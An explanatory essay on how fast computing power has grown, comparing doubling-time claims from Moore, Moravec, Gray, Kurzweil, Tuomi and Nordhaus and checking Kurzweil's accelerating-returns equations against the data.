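# How Fast Computing Doubles: Evidence for Exponential Growth in Information Technology and Its Limits as a Forecast

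## What does it mean to say that computing doubles?

Computing power, the capacity of machines to carry out calculations, has become cheaper and more plentiful by many factors of ten since the nineteenth century, when people calculated with mechanical devices. Engineers and forecasters usually express the pace of this growth as a doubling time. The most familiar example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, now usually given as two years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says that the power of information technology in general doubles about every year. Published doubling times range from about five months to more than three years. Many of them are compatible because they describe different things: parts on a chip, speed, speed per dollar, or the amount of computing that a company spends on one project.

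### Growth rates and doubling times

The yearly growth rate of a quantity, g, is the fraction by which it rises in a year, so that g = 0.49 means growth of 49 percent. If the rate holds for t years, the quantity multiplies by (1 + g)ᵗ. Setting this factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 49 percent a year, the formula gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years.

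A second version of the formula causes a lot of confusion. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on accelerating progress in AI, divides ln 2 by the instantaneous growth rate, which is the slope of the curve at one moment divided by its height. That rate equals ln(1 + g), so the two versions agree. But using the yearly percentage as the instantaneous rate gives 1.4 years for the same 49 percent. The management scholar Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, gives the growth in density of one kind of memory chip as 31 percent a year, or a doubling about every 26 months. With yearly compounding, doubling at 31 percent takes 31 months. The two figures roughly agree only if the 31 percent is an instantaneous rate.

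Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, so its doubling time never changes. On an ordinary chart it looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, it is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. This scale makes a century of growth readable, but it also makes large events look small. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, showed the chip industry's revenue on a logarithmic scale in a speech (*Keynote Transcript*, Moore 1997). The 1985 slump was barely visible on the chart, although Intel lost a third of its workforce in it.

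Growth can also be faster or slower than exponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the alternatives with one equation, in which A is the quantity, dA/dt its rate of change, k a positive constant and r a number that fixes the type of growth:

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

With r = 1, the yearly gain is proportional to the current size, and the growth is exponential. With r between 0 and 1, the quantity grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential, and its doubling time lengthens. If r is one half, the quantity grows as the square of time, so it doubles between year 10 and year 14 and takes until year 20 to double again. With r above 1, the growth is superexponential, and the doubling time shrinks. Under this equation it shrinks so fast that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No physical quantity can do that, so the equation must fail before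 then. Ord points out that superexponential growth need not reach infinity at a finite date. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but the curve stays finite at every date.

Many trends that look exponential are the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The two curves are hard to tell apart over a short period early on. Exponential growth follows the equation dA/dt = kA, where A is the growing quantity and k is its growth rate. The equation for an S-curve subtracts kA²/K from the right-hand side, where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, this term is too small to notice.

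*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), a paper on the history of economic growth, objects to any use of doubling times for growth that is not exponential, because the doubling time changes along the curve. For such growth, a doubling time describes only one date, much like the speed of a car at one moment, so the paper is right to warn against basing projections on it. But a ban goes too far, because the change in the doubling time is often what we want to know. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) plots the doubling time year by year to test whether growth is exponential at all.

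### Six quantities that people confuse

At least six different quantities go by the name of computing power or progress in computing.

- Components per chip. This is what Moore counted, and transistors (tiny electronic switches) now make up most of the total. A close relative is density, the number of transistors per unit of area. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, prefers density, because manufacturers can raise the count simply by making larger chips or by packaging several pieces of silicon together.
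- The speed of one processor, in instructions or operations per second. It can rise while the component count stands still. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991, Mollick notes, all with the same number of transistors.
- Price-performance, the speed that a dollar buys. Our World in Data (2025) defines it for graphics processors, or GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run, as calculations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. The figure rests on theoretical peak speed and on the purchase price alone, so the cost of electricity does not enter into it.
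- Operations per unit of energy. According to Zhang, the researcher Jonathan Koomey first put the doubling time of this quantity at about 1.5 years and later revised it to 2.6.
- Total installed capacity, the combined speed of all the machines in working order. It depends on how many machines people buy and keep, as well as on how good each one is.
- The computing that goes into one task, such as training a single AI model. Here the unit is a total number of operations, with no "per second" attached. A company can double it without any better hardware, by using twice as many chips or by running them for twice as long.

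The doubling time depends heavily on which of these is measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates by a research group that tracks the industry, puts the doubling time of the computing used to train leading language models at 5.2 months since 2020. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every 9 months, and the performance that a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. All three figures cover the same industry in overlapping years, but only the last describes how fast chips become better value. The 9-month figure counts new sales rather than installed capacity, which includes older chips that still run and excludes new ones not yet plugged in.

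None of the six captures how well a machine solves a problem. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021), in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics*, argue that transistor density is only a proxy for computing power, and an increasingly poor one, because the links between components, the traffic to and from memory, and the software can all limit a machine's performance. They also point out that the sensible measure depends on the work people want done, and that arithmetic per second suited a time when that work was arithmetic.

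### Records, averages and dollars

After choosing a quantity to measure, a researcher has to decide which machines to count. Nagy and colleagues count only record-holders, the machines that no earlier machine had beaten. This helps when data are old and patchy, because nobody needs a complete list of all machines ever made. However, the records show what was possible at the time, and most buyers own machines that fall short of the record.

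Among recent AI chips, the best available performance per dollar and the average across all spending have risen at different times. Epoch AI estimates the performance of the average dollar spent on AI chips in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. Google's TPU v6e entered the data in the third quarter of 2024 with nearly six times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the time. It was still the best value at the end of 2025, so a chart of records would be almost flat over those five quarters. The average, meanwhile, rose 91 percent from 2024 to 2025 as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. From 2023 to mid-2024 the average had barely moved, although Amazon's Trainium2 had by then appeared with about four times the H100's performance per dollar. Pricing explains part of the gap between best and average, but not the timing of the jumps, because Google and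 Amazon pay roughly the cost of production for their own chips while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

*Green HPC* (2024), a study of the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, found that their speed on a standard test doubled every 1.87 years on average. This growth in raw speed can reflect larger budgets and larger machines as well as better chips, because governments and companies build these machines for the highest speed and treat price as secondary.

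Comparisons based on price need to account for inflation. Without an adjustment, a machine that cost 1,000 dollars in 1925 counts as no more expensive than one that costs 1,000 dollars in 2025, although it took a far larger share of anyone's income. At 3 percent annual inflation, prices multiply by about 19 in a century, so the unadjusted comparison understates the improvement in price-performance by that factor. Over short periods the correction is small. Epoch AI finds growth of 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent without the adjustment, which gives doubling times of 1.7 and 1.9 years. Researchers also use different price indexes and base years. Nagy and colleagues use 2004 dollars and an index that covers the whole economy's output, while Epoch AI uses 2025 dollars and consumer prices.

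### Moore's two statements and the 18-month figure

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, argued that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics. These circuits combine many components on one piece of silicon, and at the time they usually cost more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. A small piece of silicon in its package costs about the same whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first lowers the cost of each. Eventually, defects ruin so many of the more crowded chips that the cost per component rises again. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components, which was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the rate to change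 much for at least ten years, and predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

Moore based his forecast on little data, but it held up well. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that the first point on his graph was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a device of about sixty components that was still in Fairchild's laboratory, with a few products in between.

A decade later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the trend into its sources. Yearly doubling since 1959 meant growth of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly the removal of wasted space. Cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four, so Moore expected the pace to slow to a doubling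 every two years by the end of the decade. Chip size and finer lines had supplied a little over nine of the sixteen doublings, or one every 1.7 years, but Moore later said that he had counted cleverness as half of the progress for simplicity, which gives two years. He expected a new type of memory chip to sustain yearly doubling for a few more years, but it lost data when stray radiation struck it, and the slowdown came at once.

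Mollick doubts that all this amounts to one law. The 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, and the 1975 version concerned the most complex chips that makers could sell. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968 because, as he later explained, hardly any product of those years came close to the potential limit. This is defensible in a graph of the most complex chips. But in 1977 Moore's business partner, Robert Noyce, reprinted the graph in popular articles with a label that no longer mentioned the selection, which made it look like a record of unbroken growth in chips generally.

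Kanellos (2003), in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, traces the 18-month figure to David House, an Intel executive who concluded that computer performance, rather than the transistor count, would double every 18 months. House reasoned, as Moore retold it in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, that the number of transistors doubled every two years while each transistor also became faster, so performance had to grow more quickly than the count. Kanellos put the actual figure at about 20 months. Moore denied more than once that the 18-month figure was his, and said in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore* in 1997, "I never said 18 months". People attributed it to him anyway, and *What Next?*, a list of research goals for computing, gives 18 months as Moore's law. It infers that the next 18 months will bring as much new processing as all the processors ever built, which applies the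 doubling to the output of the whole industry rather than the power of one chip.

### Thirty-six years of doubling

These differences of a few months look minor, and over a year or two they are. Over 36 years, a span that divides evenly by the intervals people quote most often, they become enormous:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in 36 years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 36 | about 69 billion-fold |
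| 18 months | 59% | 24 | about 17 million-fold |
| 2 years | 41% | 18 | about 262,000-fold |
| 3 years | 26% | 12 | 4,096-fold |

Applying House's 18-month doubling time to Moore's component count, which doubles every two years, overstates the result by a factor of 64 by the end of the period in the table. Even the two-month difference between House's estimate and the 20 months that Kanellos reported changes the result by a factor of five over the same period. Yet every row of the table describes exponential growth and forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Calling the growth of computing exponential therefore conveys very little without the metric and its doubling time.

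## Where does the claim of yearly doubling come from?

The claim that computing doubles every year took its present form in the late 1990s. The roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University, the computer scientist Jim Gray of Microsoft, and Ray Kurzweil each looked at about a century of calculating machines and concluded that the doubling time of price-performance (speed per dollar) had fallen to one year. Moore had reported yearly doubling in 1965, but for components per chip, and in 1975 he expected the pace to slow. The 1990s claim also includes the thesis that the growth keeps accelerating.

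### Three accounts of one century

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted the computing power of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, measured in million instructions per second (MIPS) per 1,000 dollars. By his account, this measure doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The curve bends upward on a logarithmic scale, so the growth was faster than exponential. Moravec attributed the acceleration to competition and better tools. In the 1980s, computer designers replaced drafting boards with workstations and automated more of their work. The time they needed to bring a new generation to market fell from two years to less than nine months.

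For 1900 to 1940, Moravec gives only a total speedup. He says mechanical and electromechanical calculators made calculation a thousand times faster than working by hand, which is about ten doublings in 40 years, or one every four years. But calculating machines already existed in 1900, so measuring from hand calculation may overstate how quickly the machines themselves improved.

Gray's *What Next?*, the text of his 1999 Turing Award lecture, has a similar chart. Gray multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation and divided by the price of the system over three years. The chart shows three periods of growth, with doubling times of seven years before transistors, 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and one year after 1985. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a published discussion, Kurzweil gave doubling times of three years at the beginning of the twentieth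 century, two in the middle and one at the end. He had expected the machines to form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but they formed another exponential curve.

| Period | Moravec | Gray | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early twentieth century | about 4 years (1900–1940) | 7 years (1890–1960) | 3 years (1910–1950) |
| Mid-century | 2 years (1940–1980) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) | 2 years (1950–1966) |
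| End of the century | 18 months in the 1980s, then 1 year | 1 year (since 1985) | 1 year |

Kurzweil and Gray differ widely on the early decades. From 1910 to 1960, Kurzweil's schedule gives about 18 doublings, an improvement of some 330,000-fold, while Gray's seven-year doubling gives about 140-fold. The slower the early growth was, the more sharply it must have accelerated afterwards. The growth rate rose sevenfold on Gray's figures and threefold on Kurzweil's, so projecting the acceleration forward gives very different results depending on whose figures are used.

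All three authors agree about the 1990s, but they did not reach that view independently. Gray lists Moravec among the sources of the chart, and Kurzweil has shown Moravec's chart in talks. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) provides some direct support. It reports that personal computers reached 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. A tenfold increase in four years is a doubling about every 14 months. If prices stayed roughly level, the pace of the mid-1990s was close to yearly doubling.

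Gray's lecture derives the yearly figure a second way, which weakens the case that hardware alone doubled every year. Gray attributes the doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent, which together multiply performance by 2.24 a year. Hardware improving by 60 percent a year doubles about every 18 months, the figure David House of Intel had given for processor performance. The combined rate suits Gray's example of sorting data, where speed and price-performance had both doubled yearly for 15 years. The derivation does not fit well with the chart in the same lecture, which shows raw operations per dollar doubling every year from hardware alone.

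### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, offered a reason for the trend that Moravec and Gray described. He argues that in any evolutionary process, biological or technological, the methods produced at one stage help to create the next, so progress builds on itself and grows exponentially. He adds that people devote more resources to the process as it becomes more effective, and that this second feedback makes the rate of exponential growth rise exponentially too.

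Kurzweil's evidence for computing was a chart of 49 machines, from the punched-card equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. He sorted them into five paradigms, or basic ways of building a calculating machine: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which improvement speeds up and then levels off. Engineers then move to another paradigm, and the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. On this view, Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

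The economist Arnold Kling objected that Kurzweil names several technologies that might succeed the shrinking of transistors but gives no reason why they should improve at the same rate. Kling added that forecasters who project a series from its own past run into trouble when the structure behind it changes. Kurzweil argues that a successor should appear because the approaching end of one paradigm creates pressure to do research on the next. That pressure can explain why transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but not how fast transistors then improved, so the smoothness of the whole curve remains an observation about the past that the law does not explain.

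### The equations step by step

Kurzweil put the argument into mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*. The model has two main variables. V is the speed of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Two assumptions link them, with c₁ and c₂ as constants:

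V = c₁·W

dW/dt = c₂·V

In the first equation, doubling knowledge doubles the speed of computers. In the second, doubling the speed of computers doubles the rate at which people add to knowledge. Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W. Because knowledge grows in proportion to its own size, its growth is an ordinary exponential, W = W₀·e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Speed per dollar grows at the same rate.

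To obtain acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that people spend on computation, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially as well: N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to the speed per dollar multiplied by the dollars, so dW/dt = c₂·N·V. With k standing for c₁c₂c₃, this becomes

dW/dt = k·e^(c₄t)·W

Dividing both sides by W and adding up the growth from time 0 to time t gives

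W = W₀·exp[(k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The book prints this solution without the −1, which makes the knowledge at time zero larger than W₀ but doesn't change the curve's shape. The growth rate is k·e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially, so the growth is doubly exponential. The 2001 essay makes a more serious error. It claims doubly exponential growth, but its formula raises a constant to a power proportional to t and then raises the result to another power proportional to t, which gives a constant to the power of t². The growth rate then rises only linearly, so the growth is superexponential but not doubly exponential.

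The 2005 model fits poorly with the history it is supposed to explain. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to N, the spending on computation. Kurzweil's schedule, in which the doubling time fell from three years to one, therefore implies that spending only tripled over the twentieth century. Since he put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, it would have been some 330 billion dollars a year around 1900, when the leading machines on the chart were counting census cards. Spending clearly grew by a much larger factor. If it grew a thousandfold, the model would have cut the doubling time from three years to about a day.

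One could repair the model by making knowledge depend only weakly on spending. If the growth rate followed roughly the sixth root of spending (N), a thousandfold rise in spending would triple it. But this adds steeply diminishing returns, which Kurzweil's version does not have.

### The assumption that carries the result

Even the simple exponential depends on a delicate assumption, that the growth of knowledge is exactly proportional to the knowledge already there. The general form is the equation that Ord uses to classify types of growth, written here for knowledge:

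dW/dt = k·Wᵃ

For any exponent a other than 1, the solution is

W = [W₀^(1−a) + (1−a)·k·t]^(1/(1−a))

As with Ord's r, growth is slower than exponential if a is below 1 and exponential if a equals 1. If a is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and W becomes infinite at a finite time, T = W₀^(1−a)/((a−1)·k).

Small departures of a from 1 have very large effects. Suppose that W starts at 1 and initially grows at a pace that would double it in a year. After ten years, W reaches 1,024 if a = 1, about 190 if a = 0.9, and about 135,000 if a = 1.1. In the last case, it becomes infinite in the fifteenth year.

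Kurzweil regards the linear link between knowledge and speed as conservative because, he argues, innovations multiply one another's effects. A better type of circuit, a better wiring layout and a faster algorithm each multiply the speed of the whole machine. This is a fair defence of the equation V = c₁·W. The other equation, dW/dt = c₂·V, has much less support. It holds only if a given amount of computation adds the same amount of knowledge no matter how much people already know. If engineers find the easy improvements first, each further step takes more work, and a falls below 1. The research effort behind each generation of chips has been rising, which suggests that this is happening. Learning to build better computers also requires running experiments and constructing factories, and these do not speed up in proportion to processors.

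Kurzweil also considers a model in which innovations multiply without limit, dW/dt = Cᵂ with C above 1, so that W reaches infinity at t = 1/ln C. He rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and adopts dW/dt = W + W·ln W instead. The W·ln W term represents a network effect, in which each new member adds somewhat more value than the one before. (The printed solution, exp(eᵗ), solves the equation without its first term. With W₀ = 1, the full equation gives exp(eᵗ − 1), which has the same shape.) Kurzweil says he prefers this form because the trends so far match a double exponential. The equation therefore describes the data and isn't independent evidence that the trend will continue.

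### Tuomi's objections

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi attacked the empirical basis of such claims. Tuomi argued that Moore's law, whose end people had been debating, "never was valid." He reviewed the evidence on component counts, processor performance, computing power and the quality-adjusted cost of computing, and found that the common versions of the law did not fit the data of the preceding decades. Commenting on the paper, Kling summarized the result as a doubling time closer to three years than to 18 months for every version of the law, and noted that this difference matters a great deal for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's.

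Tuomi attributes the law's reputation to its shifting meaning. Moore changed the meaning first, as Mollick also noted, and then other people did. In the 1980s they turned it into a doubling of transistors every 18 months. By the early 1990s they applied the 18 months to processor power, and later that decade to computing power at a fixed cost. Each version gained credibility from the one before. In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) went further, saying that by Moore's law "information technologies double their power every year".

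Tuomi found that the memory chip at the end of Moore's 1975 graph held 16,384 bits, but that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and the accompanying calculation used 64,000. Correcting this lengthens the doubling time only from 12 months to about 14, because 16,384 components would still mean 14 doublings in 16 years. The correction has a larger effect on Moore's estimate of how much "cleverness" had contributed, which falls from a factor of 100 to about 26. Tuomi also observed that most of the chips Intel made in 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the trend line indicated, so the line described the most complex chips rather than typical ones.

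Kurzweil had an answer to much of this in the 2001 essay, where he wrote that the measure should be speed per unit of cost. The size or number of transistors captures only one source of improvement, whereas speed per dollar also reflects better computer design. His chart of 49 machines begins half a century before the first chip and does not depend on any version of Moore's law, so the longer trend could survive even if Tuomi is right about every chip since 1959. Kurzweil, Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton were due to debate the law of accelerating returns at a conference in 2003, according to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003). Kurzweil's 2005 appendix repeats the schedule of three, two and one years.

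Tuomi and Kurzweil also disagree about causes, and this disagreement matters more for the future. Both see an industry that drives its own growth. Tuomi calls the semiconductor industry a "laboratory of endogenous growth", meaning that its growth came more from inside the industry than from the needs of users. Tuomi argues that for decades chipmakers could sell whatever they made, and that they passed most of the cost of design on to the programmers and system builders who used their general-purpose processors. Tuomi thought these unusual economic conditions were ending. Kurzweil regards the resources behind technological evolution as practically unlimited for this century, because each stage supplies better tools and new problems keep arising in markets. Tuomi's argument is stronger where any particular rate is concerned, because a general feedback between tools and progress is compatible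 with a doubling time of one year or of three.

### How transistors and clock speed add up to one year

Kurzweil gets the one-year figure, which is shorter than the doubling time of any single component of progress, by multiplying the gains from separate components. In his 2001 essay, he argues that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 24 months, and that the circuits also run twice as fast because electrons have less distance to travel. By this reasoning, computing power quadruples every 24 months, or doubles every 12.

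The geometry of transistors does not support yearly doubling. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, engineers must halve the area of each one, which shortens its sides by a factor of 1.41. If speed is inversely proportional to distance, it also rises by a factor of 1.41, not 2. Twice as many transistors, each 1.41 times as fast, give a total gain of 2.83 in 24 months, or a doubling every 16 months. Even this overstates the gain, because part of the growth in Moore's count came from larger chips, which do not shorten the distances.

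In a longer calculation based on prices, Kurzweil counts 22 doublings of the number of transistors per dollar in 34 years, and gives this as one every 1.6 years (the division comes closer to 1.5). Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, rose 1,000-fold over the same period, which is about ten more doublings. Together these make 32 doublings in 34 years, or one about every 13 months. The 1,000-fold rise contradicts the 2001 argument, in which clock speed doubled every two years and so would have risen about 130,000-fold in 34 years.

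Whether one may multiply the two factors depends on a third, which the calculation leaves out:

operations per second per dollar = (transistors per dollar) × (steps per second) × (operations per transistor per step)

The multiplication is correct if the last factor stays constant. Clock speed is a separate source of progress, since Intel doubled the 486's speed without adding transistors. But a processor with twice as many transistors seldom performs twice as many operations in each step, because designers use many of the additional transistors for memory on the chip and for circuits that prepare instructions in advance. Kurzweil lists such techniques as innovations separate from the transistor count, although the extra transistors help make them possible.

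Kurzweil's own count of doublings provides a rough check. In the 2006 talk, he said that price-performance, in instructions per second, had doubled 24 times since he arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studied in the late 1960s. That is one doubling about every year and a half for nearly 40 years, while the multiplication yields 32 doublings in only 34 years. The difference of eight doublings is a factor of 256. Kurzweil rightly notes that instructions per second do not capture all the ways in which computers have improved, since later machines handle longer numbers, for example. Even so, most of the gap is probably due to transistors that did not produce additional operations.

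Clock speeds have risen little since about 2004. Without that growth, Kurzweil's calculation leaves only transistors per dollar, which double about every year and a half as long as transistors keep getting cheaper at the old rate. The calculation works best for tasks that divide into many independent parts, such as graphics and training AI models, because manufacturers can use most of the new transistors for additional arithmetic units that work at the same time.

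### What the acceleration implies for 2026

If the growth rate tripled over the twentieth century, reached one doubling a year in 2000, and has continued on the same trend, the number of doublings per year in a given year is 3^((year − 2000)/100). For 2026 this is 3^0.26, or 1.33 doublings a year, so the doubling time should now be about nine months.

Kurzweil also fitted a curve to the data, in which S is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys:

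log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

The slope of this curve gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and about ten and a half months in 2026. Kurzweil said that computing was already doubling every year, but his own curve does not reach that pace until about 2015. His forecast also changes units. The 2001 essay assumes that calculations from 2000 onward are of the kind that neural networks use, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. A factor of 100 equals more than six years of yearly doubling.

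The doubling time has since lengthened. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts it at about sixteen months and reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The two figures agree, since 11,200-fold is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years. Yearly doubling would have given 262,000-fold. The book also describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so Kurzweil's latest chart no longer shows the acceleration that distinguished the earlier claim from an ordinary exponential. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts price-performance in 2023 at about a hundredth of what the old curve had forecast.

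Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips doubles every 1.7 years, which is even further from nine months. Sales of AI chips double every nine months, but that does not confirm the curve, because buyers can cause it by spending more.

People still repeat the older version. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), an investor's blog post, describes a double exponential that has held for more than 120 years, with yearly doubling for the past 35. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* defends Kurzweil's curve against analysts who find doubling times of two to three years, and adds one recent graphics processor to the old chart to show that the trend has persisted. A single point can show that progress has continued, but on a chart covering more than a century and well over ten orders of magnitude, a processor several years behind schedule still looks close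 to the line.

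## How fast have information technologies improved since the nineteenth century?

The charts by Moravec, Gray and Kurzweil use fairly simple measures of a machine's speed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus built a more detailed series, from clerks doing sums by hand to the personal computers of 2006. He compared 253 devices and concluded that computing had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion. Nearly all of this improvement came after the Second World War. Storage and communication have improved more slowly than computing, and the prices of memory and disks stopped following their earlier trends years ago.

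### One scale for clerks and computers

No single test suits both a clerk with a pencil and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked a series of tests into one scale. A score of 1 is the computing power of a person who can, by hand, add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds.

For machines built before about 1944, Nordhaus relied on the time they took to add, because nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. If a machine could not multiply, he assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition. In one of his sources, a 1909 publication by the adding-machine maker Burroughs, a clerk using a machine adds a column of figures in a minute and a half, a sixth of the time the same clerk needed by hand.

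A formula from Moravec turns the times for addition and multiplication into a score:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The word length is the number of bits a machine handles at once. The numerator estimates how much information one operation delivers, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven in eight operations are additions. Halving both operation times doubles the score, while doubling the memory adds only 1 to the numerator.

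For machines from the war to about 1975, Nordhaus used a similar formula that also counts the time for input and output. Later machines have scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs for tasks such as compressing files, playing chess or simulating car crashes. The VAX 11-780, which by convention runs one million instructions per second, links the scales, with a score of about 150 million.

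To convert speed into cost, Nordhaus took 10 percent of each machine's price as yearly interest and another 10 percent as yearly depreciation, divided the sum by 2,000 hours of use, and added operating costs. The results are in constant dollars.

Small errors at each link in such a chain could build up into a large one. To check, the economist Ray Fair ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. By Moravec's formula, the machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, while the chained index had put it at 410 billion. The 15 percent difference is negligible on this scale. But the check covers only arithmetic, and benchmarks of broader tasks agree less well with each other. Two of them, applied to the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999, showed improvement of 38 and 24 percent a year, and Nordhaus could not find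 out why they differed.

### Slow progress until 1944

The range from 1.7 to 76 trillion comes more from differences in what is measured than from uncertainty. In the article's main table, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, and the computing a dollar buys rose 7 trillion-fold. The computing an hour's wages buy rose 73 trillion-fold, because wages grew about ten times as much as prices.

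Very little of this improvement happened before the Second World War. In 2006 dollars, a million calculations cost $458 by hand and $92 on the median machine of 1900 to 1939, a fivefold improvement. Nordhaus estimates that the cost fell by 0.6 percent a year up to 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. As late as 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best electric calculator operator took 120.

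Manufacturers had built a total of about 690 calculating machines by 1880 and about 910,000 by 1920. The machines spread through offices long before calculation became much cheaper.

These results differ sharply from Kurzweil's doubling time of three years for the early twentieth century and Gray's of seven. Part of the reason may be that Nordhaus includes operating costs, since a better adding machine still needed a clerk to work it. The data are also poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the figures for only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three, which is equivalent to about 1.6 halvings in price. Prices halved little more than twice before the war, so an error of that size could completely change the early trend, but it hardly matters beside the roughly 40 halvings since 1945. Any claim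 about how much computing accelerated over the century therefore depends on the early data, which are the least reliable.

In a statistical test for when the trend changed, 1944 fits best, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. By then engineers were replacing mechanical parts with relays and vacuum tubes, and they were about to develop the stored program.

### Growth since the war

The trend that Nordhaus finds hardly changed across three versions of his study, although the reported growth rates fall. The working paper *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001) gives 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, or a doubling about every 1.6 years. A revision with 187 devices (Nordhaus 2002) puts the rate close to 50 percent, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The 2007 article gives 45 percent since 1945, but this is a logarithmic (instantaneous) rate. It equals 57 percent a year with ordinary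 compounding, or a doubling every 1.5 years.

The article's estimates for shorter periods are logarithmic too:

| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing (logarithmic) | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
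| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

From 1985 to 2006, these rates add up to about 20 doublings in 21 years. On this measure, Kurzweil's claim of yearly doubling described the two decades before he published *The Singularity Is Near* well. The table fits steady acceleration less well, because the doubling time lengthened for 40 years before it shortened. Nordhaus could not determine what caused the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s.

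The choice of benchmark slightly changes the measured doubling time in the years when growth was fast. From 1992 to 2002, computing per dollar doubled every 13 months on Nordhaus's index and every 16 months on WorldBench, a test that uses ordinary personal computer software.

Official statistics show much slower progress. The US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell by 18.7 percent a year relative to other prices from 1969 to 2004, so it halved every 3.7 years. Nordhaus's cost of computing halved every 1.4 years over almost the same period. Government statisticians adjust for a computer's parts and features rather than its performance. A computer also contains many parts besides its processor, and these did not become cheaper nearly as fast. In late 2005, an 809-dollar Dell computer contained an Intel processor worth 218 dollars.

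### A gap of seven orders of magnitude

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, compares the 2001 paper with other sources and finds that the paper's price scale is off by a factor of around ten million. The group's *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* repeats the warning but does not explain the discrepancy.

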